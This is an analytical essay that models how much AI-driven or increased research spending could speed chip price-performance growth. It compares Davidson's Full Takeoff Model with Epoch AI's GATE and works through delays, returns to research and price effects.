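Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could make chip technology improve faster and faster. Better chips let the same money run more AI researchers, who then design even better chips. They also consider a loop in which AI improves its own software and another in which it builds more chip factories, and conclude that each of the three could accelerate progress by itself. The two hardware loops would start more slowly than the software loop but could eventually become very fast.

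Jones's equation shows when the chip loop would accelerate. If AI does all the research, spending on AI researchers is constant, and research needs no other inputs, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to price-performance, A. Yearly progress is then proportional to A^λ × A^φ. The growth rate rises over time if λ + φ is greater than 1, which is equivalent to λ × r being greater than 1. Data from the history of graphics processors give a λ × r of 5.2, whatever the value of λ, so chips easily meet this condition. With a λ of 0.5 and an r of 10, each doubling of price-performance would raise its growth rate by about 32%.

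Cunningham and colleagues apply the same kind of condition to AI research, and their rough calculation suggests the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They also point out that a loop can accelerate for a while and then stop when a scarce input holds it back.

In chip research, that input would probably be physical experiments. If 1% more AI labour adds only b% to real research input, the condition becomes b × λ × r > 1, so b must be above 0.19. At today's level of labour, the CES example gives a b of 0.6, enough for the loop to accelerate. But b falls as AI labour outgrows the laboratories. It drops below 0.19 once labour has grown about sixfold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, or about 1,600-fold if the elasticity is 0.8. People who agree about λ and r could therefore still disagree completely about Forethought's scenario if they disagree about whether AI researchers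 can manage with few experiments.

The best reply to the objection is chip design, most of which is done on computers. Nvidia's price-performance more than doubled between the H100 and the GB300 without a new process generation, so AI designers could improve chips for some time before they needed much from process laboratories. However, not all of that gain came from design, and designers have already made several of the easiest improvements.

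AI could also learn more from each wafer by choosing better experiments and simulating the others, though simulation would help least with new materials, which engineers still have to test on real wafers.

A third reply is that companies would build more laboratories. If AI researchers became so productive that a lack of test equipment held them back, that equipment would become far more valuable, and companies would pay to get it quickly. With enough new equipment, the loop could keep accelerating. But equipment makers would need time to expand, and chip factories are already queueing to buy some of the same machines.

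The loop is also delayed because a better chip adds no AI researchers until a factory has made it in volume and a data centre has installed it. Rubin took at least a year to get from tape-out to production shipments. Even if AI finished every design overnight, a wait that long would limit the loop to fewer than ten rounds in a decade, and each round that needed a new manufacturing process would take much longer.

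## How much could a surge improve price-performance within five to ten years?

If the chip industry doubled its research spending at the end of 2026, a dollar of new chips would probably buy about 15% more computation at the end of 2031 than it otherwise would have, and about 60% more at the end of 2036. The plausible range is 7% to 32% after five years and 27% to 130% after ten. These gains would come on top of ordinary progress, which at the long-run rate of 28% a year would multiply price-performance by four in five years and by 16 in ten.

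The estimates use the same equation as the Full Takeoff Model, but with a longer delay, a larger duplication penalty and an allowance for higher pay. Davidson built that model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to 100%. Chip research is only one part of the model.

### Faster growth in budgets shows up slowly

In Davidson's model, investment takes off once AI can do about 6% of cognitive work. With his research return of 5.2, raising the growth rate of yearly research from about 5% to 17% eventually makes FLOP per dollar grow by 88% a year, doubling roughly every nine months.

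Reaching the new rate takes more than ten years because the industry has already done so much research. If research has long grown by 5.4% a year, the cumulative total equals about 18.5 years of research at today's level. Switching to 17% growth makes the first year's research only 6% larger than it would have been, which adds about 0.3% to the total.

The table shows how fast price-performance would grow after such a switch. For each lambda, r is the research return that fits the historical growth of 28%. The figures leave out the time research takes to reach products.

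| Lambda | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 28% | 35% | 42% | 57% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 28% | 40% | 53% | 74% | 88% |
| 1 | 28% | 46% | 63% | 82% | 88% |

Growth gets halfway from 28% to 88% after 8 years if lambda is 1, 12 years if it is 0.7 and 21 years if it is 0.4. Even with the lambda of 1 used in Davidson's main text, growth covers only a little over half that distance in ten years.

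With a lambda of 0.7, a gradual surge would make chips 1.35 times as cost-effective after five years as they would otherwise be, and 3.5 times after ten. If research also takes three years to reach products, these figures fall to 1.05 and 1.8.

A one-time jump in spending, which Davidson's model leaves out, would improve price-performance sooner than a gradual surge. If research doubled overnight and then grew by 5.4% a year as before, chips would be 2.1 times as cost-effective after five years, again with a lambda of 0.7 and no delay. The gradual surge takes six years to make yearly research double what it would have been otherwise. By year ten it has nearly caught up, with a 3.5-fold gain, compared with 3.8-fold for the jump.

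Davidson's model also implies that progress would slow without a surge. Yearly research once grew by about 10% and more recently by about 4%, so the growth rate of cumulative research is still falling towards the lower figure. If that rate fell to 4.5%, FLOP per dollar would grow by only 23% a year. AI chips have shown no such slowdown, perhaps because research aimed at them has grown much faster than chip research in general. Davidson expected that counting only this narrower research might reverse his prediction.

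AI could eventually add more research than the extra money does. In the simplest version of the model, if AI can do a fraction f of cognitive tasks and its effective computing power grows by 100% a year, it adds 0.7 × f × 100% to the yearly growth of research input. This exceeds the 17% from human spending once f reaches about a quarter. Davidson expects bottlenecks to push that threshold somewhat higher.

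### The one-year adoption delay

Besides this slow build-up, the Full Takeoff Model includes a delay between a chip's design and its commercial release. The default is one year, which Davidson says is an average over improvements that need new factories and those that don't. Users can set the delay to zero, for new designs that existing production lines can make immediately, or to 2.5 years, his estimate of how long it takes to build a new factory.

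One year is about right for the time from tape-out to production shipments. But a research budget also pays for the work before tape-out, so the full lead time is a little over three years for a design and about six years for a manufacturing process. Davidson agrees that the delay could be longer if ASML and other equipment makers also had to build factories, and that longer delays would make software progress more important relative to hardware.

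We can't tell from the historical record how long the delay is. When research grows at a steady rate, delays of one year and six years produce the same growth in price-performance, so both are consistent with the same r. Their effects on growth differ only when spending changes suddenly.

### Epoch AI's alternative

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI automation would affect the world economy. Its equation for hardware research is

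(dH/dt)/H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

H is the computation that a dollar of new hardware performs in a year, and I is yearly spending on hardware research. This is Jones's equation in different notation, with φ here standing for what earlier sections wrote as 1 − φ. As in Davidson's model, a sudden doubling of research therefore multiplies growth by 2^λ at once, and growth then falls back as further improvements get harder to find.

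The main difference is that *GATE* has no delay between research and better chips. With a lambda of 0.7 and the same historical growth, its equation gives a 2.1-fold gain after five years. Adding Davidson's one-year delay reduces the gain to 1.86-fold, and a three-year delay reduces it to 1.39-fold.

Epoch AI represents lead times in a different part of the model, as an extra cost of buying a lot of computing quickly. It justifies this partly by the 1.6 to 2.2 years that a chip factory takes to get from construction to production. If buyers add computing equal to a share x of everything already installed, the cost of each unit rises by a factor of

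[(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a × x)

The parameter a sets how soon the extra cost appears, and chi (χ) sets how steeply it rises. Epoch AI considers values of chi above 2. For example, if chi is 3 and a is 1, adding half the installed stock in one year costs 1.6 times as much per unit as buying slowly. Adding as much as the whole stock costs 2.3 times as much, and adding twice the stock costs 4.3 times.

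Epoch AI describes this as a steep cost of producing many chips in a short time. This cost is a sensible way to represent a shortage of factories, but it doesn't delay research. In the model, a discovery made today improves every chip sold today, however long engineers would need to turn it into a product. *GATE* is therefore too optimistic about how soon research improves chips, at least over five years.

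In both models, better hardware research improves only new chips. *GATE* assumes that the installed stock loses about 30% of its computing power a year through wear and obsolescence. If spending on chips stays constant and, after five years, new chips are 39% more cost-effective than they would otherwise have been, as in the three-year case, the whole stock performs only about 15% more computation because most of the stock predates the improvement.

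The two models also set the size of the surge differently. Davidson guesses how fast research budgets will grow. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses research spending to give consumers the greatest benefit over time. Real companies would probably spend less because rivals and customers get part of the benefit. Epoch AI offers an optional setting to account for this. It also suggests lowering lambda to reflect a shortage of human researchers, because the model measures research in money.

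Epoch AI cautions that the model's results depend on its assumptions and aren't the organisation's forecasts. It considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns.

### Doubling research, step by step

A simple example shows where the figure of 39% comes from. Suppose real research input doubles overnight, then grows by 5.4% a year as before, and the extra research takes three years to reach products. If lambda is 0.7, r must be 0.28/(0.7 × 0.054), or 7.4, to fit the historical growth of 28% a year.

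Effective research grows by 0.7 × 5.4%, or 3.78% a year, so the total accumulated before the surge equals about 26.5 years (1/0.0378) of effective research at today's rate. Doubling real input multiplies each year's effective research by 2^0.7, or 1.62.

| Step | Year five | Year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Years of surge research that have reached products | 2 | 7 |
| Effective research from before the surge, in years at today's rate | 26.5 | 26.5 |
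| Added in that time without a surge | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Added with the surge, 1.62 times as much | 3.4 | 13.0 |
| Total with the surge, divided by total without | 1.045 | 1.145 |
| The same ratio to the power 7.4: gain in price-performance | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| Lead over the old trend | 1.2 years | 3.6 years |

The whole calculation fits in one formula:

gain = [1 + (m^λ − 1) × (1 − e^(−λ × g × t))]^r

Here m is the factor by which real input rises, g is its usual growth rate, and t is the number of years since the first results reached products. With the surge, price-performance reaches about 5.6 times today's level after five years and 45 times after ten, compared with 4.1 and 16 times without it.

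The lead is the natural logarithm of the gain divided by 0.28. It is more reliable than the gain because it doesn't depend on how fast price-performance was growing before the surge. If price-performance was already rising by 49% a year, as Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, the gain would be 1.6 times after five years and 4.2 times after ten. The lead would still be 1.2 and 3.6 years, provided research had grown at the same 5.4%.

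The early lead can be estimated without the formula. In the first year after results reach products, the industry makes about 1.6 years' worth of ordinary progress. At that rate, it would be 1.25 years ahead after two years, slightly more than the 1.2 in the table. This estimate becomes less accurate over longer periods because improvements become harder to find. Growth in price-performance rises from 28% to 45% in year three, then falls to 44% by year five and 40% by year ten.

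### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption of the example. Rows that change lambda also change r, so that every row fits the same history.

| Change | Gain at year five | Gain at year ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| Lambda of 0.4 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| Lambda of 1 | 1.66 | 4.1 |
| One-year delay | 1.86 | 3.4 |
| Six-year delay | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| Half the extra money goes to higher pay | 1.19 | 1.7 |

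At year five, the length of the delay matters most because it determines whether buyers have had four years of benefit or none. No plausible lambda makes up for research that hasn't reached products. By year ten, lambda matters more than the delay. Even with a six-year delay, the gain is 1.9 times, slightly more than with a three-year delay and a lambda of 0.4.

If half the extra money goes to higher pay, a doubled budget buys only 50% more real research, which multiplies effective research by 1.5^0.7, or about 1.33. Lowering lambda from 0.7 to 0.4 with pay unchanged would have about the same effect.

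A single delay is a simplification, since some results reach buyers much sooner than others. If a third of ordinary progress came from research with a one-year delay, a third from research with a three-year delay and a third from research with a six-year delay, the gains would be 1.37 and 2.6 times. These are very close to the gains in the basic example, so the average delay seems to matter far more than the spread.

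Chip companies may also prefer to raise research budgets in stages, checking the returns each time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors in AI computing are more likely to do this than to commit everything at once. If chip companies raised real research input by 41% now and by another 41% three years later, when the first results appear, input would still double, but the gain would be only 1.16 times at year five and 2.2 times at year ten.

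### What a doubled budget would probably buy

The basic example is optimistic because it assumes that doubling spending doubles research, and because it uses a lambda near the top of the range the evidence supports. The table below replaces both assumptions with the ranges from earlier sections and keeps the three-year delay.

| Case | Rise in real input | Lambda | r | Gain at year five | Gain at year ten | Lead at year ten |
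|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | × 1.5 | 0.3 | 17 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 10 months |
| Middle | × 1.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 20 months |
| High | × 1.7 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 1.32 | 2.3 | 3 years |

In the middle case, chips sold in late 2031 would be as cost-effective as chips sold about six months later would have been without the surge. That is a small return on doubling research spending, but most of the benefit comes later.

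Adjusting for past pay rises lowers the historical growth of real research from 5.4% to 3.9%. This barely changes the middle case, where the gains become 1.16 and 1.61.

The range leaves out uncertainty about the delay, which matters at least as much over five years. In the middle case, a one-year delay would raise the gain at year five from 1.15 to 1.32, and a six-year delay would eliminate it. The gain would be larger than the table shows if the surge mostly improved designs already under way, and smaller if it mostly paid for new manufacturing processes.

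The current surge is still well short of doubling the whole industry's research spending. Nvidia's annual research spending is about $15 billion higher than in the year to January 2025, an increase equal to roughly a fifth of the $80 billion that Davidson counts as the industry's total. Under the basic example's optimistic assumptions, an increase of that size would improve price-performance by only 7% after five years and 25% after ten.

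### Treating all research as one pool

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses a single formula for hardware research, so a dollar spent on a new circuit counts the same as a dollar spent on a new way to etch silicon. *GATE* also has only one equation for hardware.

The distinction between design and process research matters because most of the extra money so far has gone to design. If each contributes half of ordinary progress and only design research doubles, then with a lambda of 0.7 and a three-year delay, the gain is 1.18 times at year five and 1.65 times at year ten. If both doubled, the gains would be 1.39 and 2.7 times. The design-only figures may be too high, since designers depend on process research for denser transistors, faster memory and larger packages.

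Counting only research on AI chips would make the same surge look larger, but each doubling would achieve less. If research on AI chips was already growing by 20% a year, doubling it would put progress 1.0 year ahead of trend after five years and 2.4 years ahead after ten, compared with 1.2 and 3.6 in the basic example.

### Returns may fall as chips improve

The calculations above keep r constant. Davidson lowers it by the same amount for each tenfold improvement as chips approach physical limits. If chips could become at most ten million times as cost-effective as today's, for example, r would fall by a seventh of its current value with each tenfold gain.

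That would hardly affect the basic example after five years, when the gain would be 1.35 instead of 1.39. After ten years it would be 2.3 instead of 2.7. Ordinary progress over the decade would also fall from 16-fold to 13-fold. *GATE* imposes a similar ceiling by multiplying growth by a factor that shrinks steadily as hardware approaches its limit.

Neither version predicts when a particular source of improvement, such as shorter number formats, will run out. If nothing replaces it, r could fall well before the ceiling has a noticeable effect. A new kind of hardware could raise r again, and Davidson says progress might be faster in a new paradigm.

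### Very large surges give absurd answers

A doubling of research spending is within the range that individual chip companies have experienced, but much larger increases are outside it. For those increases, small changes in the assumptions alter the forecast enormously.

If real research rose tenfold overnight, the basic example would give a gain of 6.7 times after five years and 132 times after ten. Combined with ordinary progress, that would make chips more than 2,000 times as cost-effective within a decade. With a lambda of 0.3, which is safer for such a large increase, the gain after ten years would be 5.8 times. Both versions fit the history equally well.

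The larger figure is not a credible forecast, because the equation ignores the wait for test wafers and the shortage of skilled people.

Davidson caps research spending at 3% of world output, about $2.5 trillion a year when he wrote. That was roughly 35 times his figure for chip research and more than the world spent on all research. Budgets growing 17% a year would take about 20 years to reach the cap, so it hardly affects a ten-year forecast. But even ten years of growth at that rate would raise yearly research spending more than fivefold, well beyond any increase whose effects we can judge from the industry's history.

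### Buyers may not get the savings

All these figures describe how much research improves chips, but a rush of demand can also make the same chip more expensive. Davidson deliberately ignores this possibility. He attributes every increase in FLOP per dollar to better chips and assumes that every increase in spending on computing buys more chips. In effect, he assumes that the price of a chip stays constant over long periods.

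That doesn't match the history of AI chips well, since Nvidia's flagship chips have become far more expensive. Davidson acknowledges that part of the growth in spending probably paid for better chips. Correcting for this would attribute more of the past growth in the world's computing power to research, though he expects the overall effect on his results to be small.

Over five years, higher prices could cancel the whole benefit of a surge. In the earlier example of *GATE*'s purchase costs, buyers who double their computing in a single year pay 47% more per unit than buyers who expand it by half. That increase is larger than the 39% gain in the basic example and three times the gain in the middle case. Research would still make chips cheaper than they would otherwise be, but buyers would pay more per unit of computation than if demand had stayed lower and research had not increased.

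The boom that pays for extra research also causes the shortage, so the two are likely to come together. The shortage can raise prices within months, while the research takes years to improve chips. Once new factories catch up with demand, prices can fall again, and buyers would then benefit from the better chips too.
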